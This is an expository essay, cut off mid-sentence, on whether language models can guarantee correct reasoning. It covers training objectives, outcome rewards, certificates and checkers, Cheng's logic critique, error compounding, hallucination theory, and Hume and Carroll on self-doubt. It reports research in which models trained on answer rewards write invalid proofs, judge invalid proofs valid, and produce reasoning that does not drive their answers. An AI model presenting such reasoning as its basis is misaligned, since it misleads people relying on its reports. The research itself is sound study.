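# Whether language models can guarantee correct reasoning, and how their unverified reasoning compares with human reasoning

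## What a guarantee of correct reasoning would be

Large language models are programs that produce text, and people now use them to solve equations, prove theorems and write software. Many of their answers are right, but a model can produce a right answer without anything in the process showing that it is right. Some critics conclude that the models are not reasoning. Others reply that human reasoning has the same limitation. A mathematician who sees that a step follows, or a programmer who reads over a function and finds nothing wrong, also reaches a conclusion by a process that includes no proof of its own correctness. Much of the dispute depends on the meaning of "guarantee", which here is a basis for concluding that an output is correct.

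### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula behind the first stage of training, which adds up log P(uᵢ | the tokens before uᵢ) over a huge body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make that sum as large as possible, so that the model gives a high probability to the token that actually came next. The formula has no term for truth, so truth influences training only to the extent that the training text tends to be true.

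A language model usually picks each token partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Evaluators therefore often report pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if any of K tries succeeds. Suppose a model gets a certain problem right 70% of the time, and the tries are independent. Its pass@5 on that problem is 99.8%, but the probability that all five tries are right, its all-correct rate or pass^5, is 17%. In training, the model always continues from the real text, even after a wrong guess. In use, it continues from its own earlier output, so an early mistake in a long argument becomes part of the text that later steps build on.

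Many models now write a chain of thought before the final answer, generating it token by token like the rest of their output. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described an influential way to train this ability. Its researchers gave a model problems with known answers and had it write its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. A simple program checked the final answer against the known one or, for programming problems, ran the code on test cases. The reward depended on the result of this check and on whether the output followed the format. The researchers put no constraint on the reasoning itself because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, the model's accuracy on single tries rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

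For each question, the system samples 16 outputs and gives each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the whole output more or less likely according to that one number. If, ignoring the format reward, 4 of the 16 outputs end in the right answer and score 1 while the other 12 score 0, each right output has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. An output that reaches the right answer because two mistakes cancel out gets the same +1.7 as a flawless one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticize answer rewards in general for this reason, and report that models trained with them still often wrote invalid proofs and often declared invalid proofs valid.

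In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether written reasoning affects the answer in small open models. They trained a model of 3 billion parameters on 40 tasks with a reward for the final answer, then cut its chain of thought short at each successive token and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the reasoning mattered less after training. On 18, it hardly mattered after training, which suggests that the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote the reasoning. The finding is limited because the model could learn many of these tasks without written steps. Where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, the reasoning came to matter more, and a little prior training on good worked examples also helped a good deal.

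One way to check a model's output is to compare its answer with a stored one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists others: a vote among many sampled answers, a separate verifier that scores candidates, and rewards for intermediate steps. All of these can fail. Sampled answers can agree on an error, and a verifier that is itself a model can be wrong. Even the plain comparison of answers is unreliable. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) examines the available programs for it and reports that one dropped the exponent when it read the answer a².

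A language model generates text by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next token, and this computation includes no separate check of the reasoning. It runs the same way whether the text so far is a careful argument or nonsense. A trained network may well have learned something that works like a test of whether a line follows, but nobody can identify it and show that it always operates. When a user asks a new question, there is usually no stored answer to compare with the model's. The checks made during training shaped the model, but they don't verify its new answers.

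### Validity, truth, reliability and calibration

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A valid argument can still have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false, as in "All primes are odd; 2 is a prime; therefore 2 is odd." An argument can also be invalid even though its premises and conclusion are all true, as in "All primes above 2 are odd; 97 is odd; therefore 97 is a prime." This argument is invalid because replacing 97 with 95 keeps the premises true but makes the conclusion false.

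Suppose someone always uses the second argument and so calls every odd number prime. Reliability is how often a process gives correct results on a stated kind of task. This person is right about 24 of the 50 odd numbers below 100, so the method is 48% reliable on that task. The task has to be stated because reliability can differ between tasks. On odd numbers below 10, the method is right 3 times out of 5. Calibration is the match between confidence and success. If the person were 48% confident in every verdict, their calibration over the odd numbers below 100 would be perfect, but their reason for calling 97 prime would still apply equally to 95, which is not prime.

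A process that is right 999 times in 1,000 gives its users strong reason to believe its next answer. But that reason is still based on the process's record, so it applies equally to the one answer in a thousand that is wrong.

### A certificate for one output

A guarantee can cover a single output, every output of a process, or a stated share of outputs. A single output can be guaranteed by a certificate, which is something delivered with an answer that lets others check it without trusting whoever produced it. For example, if the task is to factor 8,633, the pair 89 and 97 is a certificate because anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm the answer, whether they came from a mathematician, a chatbot or a lucky guess. Finding the factors is more work than checking them, since someone who tried the primes in order would fail 23 times before reaching 89.

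The certificate shows that 8,633 is not prime, but it doesn't show that 89 is prime, which would require showing that no number from 2 to 88 divides it. Any number that can be factored has a factor no larger than its square root, so it is enough to try 2, 3, 5 and 7. Often no such shortcut is available. One example is the claim that no odd number below 10³⁰ equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. A single counterexample, given with its factors, would refute the claim and be easy to check. Establishing the claim requires checking the whole range or finding a proof, because even a billion numbers that pass the test leave the others open.

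Many methods for checking models can confirm an answer without showing whether others are missing, which Yin (2026) calls the "completeness blind spot" in *Grading the Graders*. For example, substituting 3 into x² = 9 confirms that 3 is a solution but doesn't reveal that −3 is missing. Yin adds that no amount of sampling removes this blind spot, and that better calibration doesn't change what passing a check guarantees. This seems right when there are too many cases to try them all, but when the range is small, trying every case is a proof.

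Computer scientists worked out the general idea long before language models. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that takes an input x and returns an output y and a witness, or certificate, w that y is correct. A checker, a mechanical procedure with fixed rules, then takes x, y and w and accepts or rejects.

One of their examples is the greatest common divisor. Suppose a program reports that the largest number dividing both 8,633 and 8,188 is 89. It is easy to confirm that 89 divides both, but perhaps a larger number does too. An extended version of Euclid's ancient procedure also returns the numbers 37 and −39, and these settle the matter:

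37 × 8,633 − 39 × 8,188 = 89

Two small integers are enough to show that 8,633 and 8,188 have no common divisor larger than 89, because any number that divides both also divides the left-hand side, and therefore divides 89.

Another example is an algorithm that checks whether the points of a network can be split into two groups so that every link runs from one group to the other. If they can, the split is its own certificate. If they can't, the algorithm returns a closed loop with an odd number of links. The points around such a loop would have to alternate between the groups, which is impossible with an odd number of points. A network of 50 points can be split in more than 500 trillion ways, and a single triangle of links rules out all of them. So a short certificate can sometimes prove that nothing of some kind exists. This depends on whether someone has found the right mathematics, and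 McConnell and colleagues admit that for many problems nobody has. They also stress that the user only needs to understand why this certificate proves this answer, not why a certificate always exists or how the program found it. The program can therefore be as complicated as one likes, and it could be a language model instead of a conventional program.

All of this needs a sound checker, one that never accepts an incorrect certificate. Some useful checks are not sound. McConnell and colleagues mention that al-Khwarizmi, in his book on algebra, already described a partial check of multiplication. Casting out nines is a familiar check of this sort. It checks 89 × 97 = 8,633 by adding up the digits of each number until one digit remains. The factors give 8 and 7, and their product, 56, gives 2. The answer 8,633 also gives 2, so it passes, but so does the wrong answer 8,363, which has two digits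 swapped.

*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) points out that an error in a certifying program goes unnoticed only if the program gives a wrong output and the checker fails to reject the certificate. Users therefore need to trust the checker rather than the program, and the checker is usually much shorter. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) develops a method for proving checkers correct.

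### A proof about a process, and a bound on its errors

One could instead prove that the process is correct, which would cover every output at once. Euclid's procedure has such a proof. But proving a procedure correct does not prove that a program implements it correctly. In 1991 Mehlhorn and his colleague Näher added a program to their software library LEDA that decided whether a network can be drawn flat without any links crossing. The algorithm was well known to be correct. In 1993 a researcher sent them such a drawing of a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw this way. The program had a bug, which took them some days to find, and the episode convinced them that programs should justify their answers. McConnell and colleagues note that, strictly, a proof about a program would also have to cover the compiler, the operating system and the processor.

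Proving that a language model reasons correctly would first require a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and nobody has one for "answer any question correctly". Narrower properties are easier to guarantee. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) describes a system in which one model selects statements from a given text and another draws an inference from them. The design guarantees that the steps connect, but the paper acknowledges that it can't guarantee each step is logically correct, because language models carry out the steps. If the first model picks two unrelated statements, the second might draw a nonsensical conclusion.

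The remaining kind of guarantee covers a share of outputs and comes from testing. Suppose a model answers 300 randomly drawn questions and gets all of them right. If its true error rate were 1% or more, the probability of this result would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million questions without an error. The bound holds only for questions drawn in the same way as the test questions, so it is of little use to someone with an unusually hard problem. It also assumes that the marking is right. Yin argues that a second language model is not an independent standard for marking, because its mistakes may have the same source as the first one's. The bound also does not show which answers are wrong.

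Most conclusions, whether people or models reach them, come with no certificate and no proof about the process behind them. They are unverified reasoning, meaning that no checker has passed them. Anyone who accepts them relies on a record of past success or on the opinion of a fallible judge.

### Four views

Cheng (2025), in *Why Cannot Large Language Models Ever Make True Correct Reasoning?*, argues that models cannot reason correctly because nothing in the way they work certifies a conclusion. Others hold that no reasoner, human or machine, can certify itself, so this requirement would disqualify people too. Some hold that human proof still earns a kind of trust that model output does not. Others would look for the guarantee outside the reasoner, in a checker such as the core of a proof assistant (software that checks a formal proof step by step), which can accept or reject an argument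 regardless of who or what produced it.

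## The view that models cannot reason correctly because nothing in them certifies a conclusion

Jingde Cheng, a professor emeritus at Saitama University in Japan, has been designing logics, and programs that draw conclusions with them, since the 1990s. In his 2025 paper, Cheng calls the reasoning ability of language models an illusion and holds that their working principle rules out correct reasoning permanently. Cheng (2024), in *Automated Generation of Massive Reasonable Empirical Theorems by Forward Reasoning*, had already set out the theory behind this while proposing that such programs could supply the models with new training data. The 2025 paper drew an online rebuttal, *Beyond Formalism*, which summarizes the argument before attacking it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

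1. Reasoning is correct only if its premises give conclusive and relevant evidence for its conclusion.
2. Logic supplies the criterion for deciding whether they do.
3. A language model predicts text. It contains no logic, so it can assess how plausible a continuation is but not whether it is correct.
4. Therefore a language model can never reason correctly.

Cheng holds that an argument's correctness depends only on the connection between its premises and its conclusion, not on whether either is true. Different logics define that connection differently, so an argument can be valid in one logic and invalid in another. He also distinguishes reasoning, the search for new conclusions, from proving, the search for a justification of a statement somebody has already put forward. A model that proves a conjecture is therefore not reasoning in his sense, even if the proof is perfect. But he wants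 a logical criterion for both, so his objection to models applies to proving too.

Cheng hopes for a logic that guarantees every conclusion drawn from correct premises, so that we could accept each one without evaluating it. He thinks a logic can do this only if it meets three demands, which he calls relevance, ampliativity and paraconsistency. In his view, the classical logic taught in most textbooks meets none of them.

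### Cheng's three demands on a logic

Classical logic treats "if A then B" as true whenever A is false or B is true. So "if 7 is even, then Paris is in France" is true, and so is "if 7 is even, then Paris is in Spain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* gives a similarly odd argument, with the premise that the moon is made of green cheese and the conclusion that it either is or isn't raining in Ecuador now. The conclusion can't be false, so the argument can't lead from truth to falsehood, which makes it classically valid even though the premise does nothing to support the conclusion.

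Logicians began building relevant logics in the 1950s to exclude such arguments. In the best-known system, R, one can write a proof by numbering each assumption and listing beside each later line the numbers of the assumptions actually used to derive it. An assumption whose number is missing from the last line doesn't count as a premise. "If A then B" can be a theorem of R only if A and B share at least one basic sentence.

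Cheng requires more than shared content. The two sides of "If 6 is even and 6 is perfect, then 6 is even" share content, but the conclusion doesn't need "6 is perfect". In his "strong relevant logics", every basic sentence in a theorem must occur at least once on the premise side and at least once on the conclusion side. "6 is perfect" occurs only on the premise side, so the statement is not a theorem.

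Ampliativity means that reasoning should add something. We should learn that the conclusion is true by the end of the reasoning, and not need to know it already in order to accept the premises. Suppose someone knows that a match did not take place and, on that basis alone, asserts "if it rained, the match did not take place". Classical logic allows this. If they then hear that it rained and conclude that the match did not take place, they have gone in a circle. (Philosophers more often use "ampliative" for inferences such as generalizing from a sample, where the conclusion could be false even though the premises are true. Cheng has something different in mind, since he wants the evidence to be conclusive.)

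In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, a principle called explosion. If a hospital's records say both that a patient is allergic to penicillin and that the patient is not, anyone may validly derive from them that the patient is 200 years old. Cheng points out that real bodies of knowledge often contain contradictions, so he wants a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. He also demands that a statement's absence from the records not imply that it is false. If the records don't show that the patient is diabetic, it shouldn't follow that the patient isn't. He thinks his own family of logics is probably the only one at present that meets all his demands.

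### What the standard would exclude

Explosion is hard to get rid of because a few harmless-looking steps lead to it. The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave a short derivation, which works like this for the hospital's records:

1. The patient is allergic, and the patient is not allergic.
2. So the patient is allergic.
3. So the patient is allergic or the patient is 200 years old.
4. But, from line 1, the patient is not allergic.
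5. So the patient is 200 years old.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a step. Most relevant logicians reject the last one, which is an instance of disjunctive syllogism: A or B; not A; therefore B. This is a lot to give up. The Logic Notes' *Paradoxes of Implication* invites readers to imagine doing a sudoku without it. Mathematicians rely on it too. An easy way to show that 89 is prime is to note that it is either prime or divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and that none of these divides it.

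According to *Relevantism, Material Detachment, and the Disjunctive Syllogism Argument* (2020), logicians who reject disjunctive syllogism usually do so on the ground that it sometimes leads from truth to falsity. That can happen only if some statement is both true and false. If A is such a statement, "A or B" and "not A" are both true, even when B is false. Most mathematicians don't think any such statement exists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rejection of disjunctive syllogism as one of the most controversial parts of relevance logic. Neil Tennant's Core Logic keeps the rule and blocks Lewis's derivation by restricting how valid arguments may be chained together, a restriction that is also unfamiliar to mathematicians.

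In the 1970s Robert Meyer took the standard axioms for whole numbers, which make up Peano arithmetic, and replaced the classical logic underneath them with the relevant logic R. *A Fresh Look at Relevant Number Theory* (Slaney, 2024) explains that Meyer's system comes with an elementary proof that it never yields a false equation. The proof reinterprets the system on a clock with n hours. Every theorem still holds on every such clock, in a sense that tolerates contradictions. On a five-hour clock, 2 + 2 is 4 but 5 is 0, so "2 + 2 = 5" fails and the system can't prove it. Every other false equation also fails on some clock. This guarantee covers every output of a process, and Gödel's theorems rule out an equally elementary one for classical arithmetic.

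However, relevant arithmetic can't prove every theorem of ordinary arithmetic, as Friedman and Meyer showed with an example in *Whither relevant arithmetic?* (1992). Slaney describes a way to recover all the missing theorems by adding an axiom that makes every false equation imply that all numbers are equal. But the only clock that still satisfies the axioms then has a single hour. Every equation holds on that clock, so the elementary proof that no false equation follows from the axioms no longer works.

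These results are about R, and Cheng's logics are stricter. For example, R has "if A and B, then A" as an axiom, and his logics don't. The Logic Notes call it an open question whether even ordinary relevant logic can reconstruct important mathematical theories. Even if the theorems could be recovered, the original proofs could still fail, because Cheng's standard applies to arguments. The argument above about 89 would fail even if a different argument for the same conclusion passed. Mathematicians routinely eliminate cases, so the standard, taken literally, probably excludes most of what they have published. Cheng might accept this, but then failing the standard would not distinguish models from people.

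A critic of language models doesn't need a standard as strict as Cheng's logics, however. Classical logic never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, as long as nothing is both true and false. A critic who used classical validity as the standard could still object that a model applies no criterion of validity.

### Whether a text predictor can apply a criterion

According to *Beyond Formalism*, Cheng objects that models are statistical predictors that learned from human text and have no internal logic system or mechanism for evaluating correctness.

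The description of the training is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A program could write derivations in some logic by giving equal probability, at each step, to every line that follows from the earlier ones by the logic's rules, and zero to everything else. It would only assign probabilities to continuations and pick one, yet it would never write an invalid line. So whether a text predictor applies a criterion of validity depends on how it computes the probabilities.

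So the premise has to be an empirical claim about existing models, and there is some evidence for it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses planning problems in which colored blocks must be arranged in a certain stack. Models can often solve these when the problem uses familiar words but fail when it uses unfamiliar ones, although the logic is the same. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) tested chains of inference about categories, using facts that were true, false or about invented things. The model did much better with true facts, and its accuracy with them did not drop as the chain grew from three steps to five. A system that applied rules by their form would do equally well on all of these problems. The better results with true facts suggest that the model partly relied on facts about the world learned in training.

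Those models date from 2022, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports on newer work. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct chains of thought with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. A model that the laboratory trained only on correct chains of thought still sometimes wrote invalid ones on the way to a correct solution. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that models do "approximate retrieval" from their training text, and that the chain of thought works like the mumbling people do to jog their memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view and says that the company's model reasons as a human would. He attributes related critical findings by Apple researchers to a training quirk in now-obsolete models.

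Kambhampati's experiments mostly concern the written reasoning. The computation behind an answer could follow logical rules even when the text does not, but nobody has shown that it always does. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) contrasts models with theorem provers, conventional programs that derive conclusions by rules. People can trust a theorem prover because the computation that produces its sentences mirrors the logical structure of the problem, whereas a model's arguments are often but not always valid. The same paper rejects a different objection, that models can't reason because they have no contact with the world. The rules of logic are the same whatever the subject, so someone can reason well about things they have never encountered.

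### How a conclusion was found and what supports it

Cheng's argument could be taken to show that models can't guarantee that every output is correct, that they never produce a correct argument, or that they don't reason at all. People often move between these claims without noticing, and his premises support them to very different degrees.

They do support the claim about guarantees. If nobody can identify a criterion that a model always applies, then the model's reaching a conclusion does not establish that the conclusion follows. This argument does not depend on relevant logic, and it would apply even to a model that made only one mistake in a million answers.

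Models can produce correct arguments, since an argument's validity doesn't depend on where it came from. The certificate for the greatest common divisor of 8,633 and 8,188 would be just as valid if someone had dreamed it. Philosophers have long separated how people discover an idea from how they justify it, a distinction Hans Reichenbach made well known in 1938. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. That solution is a proof if each step follows from the ones before, regardless of what happened inside the model.

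Cheng defines the correctness of an argument by the connection between its premises and its conclusion, without mentioning the reasoner. He also defines valid reasoning as reasoning whose arguments are "justified based on some logical validity criterion". This could mean that the reasoner has to use the criterion, or only that the arguments have to satisfy it. On the second reading, a model's valid argument counts as valid reasoning, so Cheng's conclusion about models requires the first.

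Whether models reason at all then depends mostly on the definition. *Position: AI Reasoning Requires Process Validity* agrees with Cheng that reasoning requires a valid process, and warns against confusing reasoning with speech that resembles it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* defines reasoning functionally, as the ability to break a problem down, apply logical rules and reach a correct conclusion, and accepts that models can do this. Neither definition changes what a user is justified in believing about a particular answer.

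If a model gives a complete proof and the user can check every line, it makes no difference whether the model retrieved the proof or reasoned it out. But when the model gives only an answer, or a proof that nobody has time to read, the only evidence for the conclusion is the process that produced it, so it matters a great deal whether that process tends to be right for the right reasons. In Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says she wants right answers for right reasons because people could then trust the models, including in areas where they can't verify the results. The strongest version of Cheng's concern is therefore about trust in unchecked answers.

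### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a different argument in talks in 2023. Suppose that each token a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, that these errors are independent, and that there is no way back from one. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign of the models. The same calculation applies to steps of reasoning:

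| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The arithmetic is correct, and it explains why a model that seems almost perfect on single steps can be poor at long problems. But the result depends mostly on its assumptions, such as the assumption that errors are independent. If a model misreads one problem in 100 and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes on the other 99, then each step is right 99% of the time, and so is the whole chain. If instead every chain of 100 steps contains exactly one mistake, each step is still right 99% of the time on average, but no chain is entirely right. So 99% reliability per step is compatible with anything from 0% to 99% for the whole chain, and 37% is the value when errors are independent.

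The assumption that a model cannot recover from a mistake is also too strong. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. Experiments on self-correction give mixed results, so they don't justify assuming a repair rate that high. But *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* found that in some of its tests, the model recovered from invalid or misleading steps and produced a correct proof.

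LeCun's formula also doesn't determine e, the chance of a fatal error at each token. If a model writes 5,000 tokens per answer and is right 78% of the time, which was DeepSeek's accuracy on the AIME competition, the formula implies a fatal error about once in 20,000 tokens. It is consistent with that rate but doesn't predict it or rule out a lower one. The calculation shows that a long argument, whether written by a person or a model, is likely to be correct only if errors are very rare or are often repaired.

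### Why trained models state falsehoods

LeCun's argument takes the error rate as given. In their 2024 paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala tried to show where some of the errors come from. They considered facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts.

Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them state a fact that appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate from statistics gives about a 20% chance that the next statement from the same source will be new. A model whose probabilities match the source will therefore assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. But it cannot tell which of these are true, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. So nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements, even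 if every statement in the training text was true.

In the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Vempala and Edwin Zhang extended the argument to errors of any kind. They compared generating statements with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, tested on an equal mix of valid statements and randomly chosen errors. They proved that a model's error rate when generating is at least about twice the error rate on the judging task, minus two correction terms that are usually small.

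The connection depends on a threshold for judging statements valid. Suppose there are N possible errors, and a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/N. Each error makes up 1/(2N) of the test mix, so the model generates any error that passes the threshold with more than twice the probability it has in the mix. The threshold can also wrongly reject valid statements. A calibrated model must put about as much probability below the threshold as real text does. There are few valid statements compared with errors, and the model gives each one below the threshold very little probability, so most of the probability there must go to errors. If judgments based on the threshold are wrong 10% of the time, the model will therefore generate errors about 20% of the time or more.

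This is perhaps the closest thing to a precise version of Cheng's complaint. A model whose probabilities do not separate valid statements from invalid ones will produce invalid ones, and the theorem gives a lower bound on how often. But if the probabilities separate them well, the bound falls toward zero and the theorem no longer implies any errors. Kalai and Vempala note that their argument gives no statistical reason for errors in systematic subjects such as arithmetic, where the answer follows from the question and a model could in principle learn to compute it. Logic and most of mathematics are like arithmetic in this way, although a problem can still be too hard for a given model.

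The bounds also assume that the model is calibrated. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and his coauthors expect this to be true after the first stage of training but not necessarily after later stages. The bounds also don't apply to a system that is free to abstain. The paper gives the example of a program, which anyone could build, that never states a falsehood because it answers only with a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

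"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes models' frequent guessing to the way people grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with probability p of being right then expects p − 9(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 90%. This would reduce the number of false statements, but up to one in ten answers at the threshold would still be wrong, so it would not certify the answers the model does give.

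*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that abstains on a different basis. It derives each answer from stated evidence by named rules and returns the derivation with the answer. When it can't construct a derivation, it returns a probability of 0.5, meaning "unknown". The paper's claim that the system has no mechanism for hallucinating is too strong, because a derivation supports its conclusion only if the evidence and rules are right and the program translated the question correctly from ordinary language. Such a system also can't help with problems for which it finds no derivation, which include many that people bring to language models.

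## The view that no reasoner, human or machine, can certify itself

A derivation helps only if someone checks it, and checking is also reasoning. Suppose a student wants to know whether her proof of a lemma is right. She can reread it, but she may miss the same gap twice. She can write down a rule for checking proofs, but then she has to understand the rule and apply it correctly. She can ask a colleague, but the colleague also has to reason about the proof, and she has to judge the colleague's competence. Each check may make a mistake less likely, but anyone who requires all reasoning to be checked must also require every check to be checked, without end. People therefore cannot conclusively certify their own reasoning any more than models can, and those who hold this view conclude that this limitation cannot disqualify models without also disqualifying people.

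A mechanical checker does not obviously end the series of checks. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that the proof assistant Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself.

As a reply to Cheng the argument is new, but its parts are much older than computers.

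### Hume on doubting one's own judgment

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume writes that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes. Someone who has finished a calculation should therefore be only as confident in it as their record with such calculations allows. In this way "all knowledge degenerates into probability". Hume thinks this applies even to adding two numbers. Summing a long column of figures is only a series of such additions, so if each one were certain, the total would be certain too, and no merchant believes that it is. The compounding of small errors that LeCun described in models supports Hume's argument.

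Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, gives the example of someone who has solved a quadratic equation, will lose $1,000 if the answer is wrong, and can buy insurance against the loss. If 95% of their past solutions were right, the insurance is worth $50 to them.

Hume then argues that the figure of 95% is itself a judgment that could be mistaken, so if we follow reason, we must doubt it too, then doubt our estimate of that doubt, and so on without end. He argues that each new doubt weakens the original belief, and that nothing finite can survive endless reductions, so in the end no belief remains. He means that we would have no opinion about the answer, not that we would be sure it was wrong. As Millican explains, Hume measures evidence roughly by the surplus of successes over failures, so zero on his scale corresponds to a probability of one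 half.

Hume thought this argument contained no error, but he did not think anyone could live by it. He wrote that nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe, and that after a step or two the doubts become too strained to affect us. He took this as evidence that belief depends more on custom and feeling than on reasoning.

### Whether repeated doubt must destroy belief

This argument contains an error, however, because endless reductions don't have to add up to a total loss. If a rope one meter long loses a quarter of a meter, then an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on, it never gets shorter than half a meter.

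It is also doubtful that each new doubt cuts down the original belief in the way Hume supposes. Millican contrasts several cases. In a bet that pays only if every horse in a series wins, each added race lowers the chance of winning. If Hume's levels of judgment worked like that, with a probability of 95% at each, 100 levels would leave a probability of 0.6%. But an answer to an equation does not become wrong because the solver misjudged their own record. Suppose that the answer has a 95% chance of being right if the estimate of the record is sound, and a 60% chance if it is not. If the estimate is 95% likely to be sound, the probability that the answer is right is

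0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%

Suppose the same two figures apply at every higher level. One more level of doubt then lowers the result to about 92.6%, and another lowers it to 92.4%. However many levels we add, the result never falls below 92.3%, because each new doubt affects it only through all the levels in between.

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid objected that a further judgment about one's own reliability should strengthen the original belief if it is favorable. A person who checks their records and finds that they were right 97% of the time, rather than the 95% they had assumed, has more reason to trust their answer. Millican says such evidence is more like an extra witness than an extra link in a chain of rumor.

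Millican's main objection is that reason does not oblige us to continue the series. Further reflection is useful only if there is information to base it on. Suppose someone has often estimated their own success rate, and later feedback has shown the estimates to be three percentage points too high each time. They should then lower 95% to 92%, which raises the value of the insurance to $80, but they still have no reason to change their solution to the equation. Hardly anyone has a record of how well they make such corrections, so there is no information on which to base the next level. Ted Morris, a scholar whom Millican quotes, replies that stopping anywhere is arbitrary unless the last judgment is infallible, but a lack of further evidence is a good reason to stop.

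So Hume's regress does not destroy belief, but his starting point still holds. When people reason with fallible faculties, their conclusions may be wrong, and so may any check they make with those faculties. The counter-argument needs only this premise. According to *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, even Reid, who attacked Hume's reasoning harshly, agreed in the end that nobody can defend reason by means of reason.

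### Carroll's tortoise

Hume was concerned with mistakes in applying rules. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice in Wonderland*, described a difficulty that would remain even for a reasoner who never made any. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue in the journal *Mind* in 1895, has the Tortoise take three statements from Euclid's geometry:

- A: Two things that are each equal to a third are equal to each other.
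- B: Two sides of this triangle are each equal to a third thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force him to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has Achilles write C down and grants it, but still does not accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise has him write down D, the statement that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He grants D too, and still does not accept Z. When the narrator passes by some months later, they have recorded 1,001 steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

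Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, note that nobody published a reply to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, although philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* draws the usual lesson that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. The rule at issue is modus ponens, which lets us infer Q from "if P then Q" and P. Following the rule is an action. If we write the rule down as another premise instead, nothing follows from it until somebody applies a rule to it.

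Cheng demands that a reasoner have a logical criterion. Storing a statement of the criterion inside a model would not be enough, because the model would also have to act on it, just as a student who can recite modus ponens must also apply it. A conventional theorem prover avoids the Tortoise's trap because its program carries out the rule without first consulting a premise that it should, but carrying out a rule does not show that the rule is good.

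Any argument that a rule of inference is sound must itself use some rule, and an argument that uses the rule in question cannot establish that the rule is sound. For example, it is a fallacy to infer P from "if P then Q" and Q. Someone who reasons this way could argue, "If my rule were sound, it would often lead to true conclusions. It often does. Therefore it is sound." This argument follows the rule. So a reasoner's ability to defend its methods by using them is no evidence that they are good, since bad methods can be defended in the same way.

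### What Gödel's and Löb's theorems imply about self-trust

In 1931, Kurt Gödel answered a question of this kind exactly for formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that a machine could apply, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, his second theorem is roughly that a consistent formal system containing a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Peano arithmetic is one such system.

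The proof relies on a way of coding statements and proofs as numbers, which lets a system for arithmetic express claims about its own proofs. Gödel used it to construct a sentence G that is true exactly if the system has no proof of G. The argument then has three steps:

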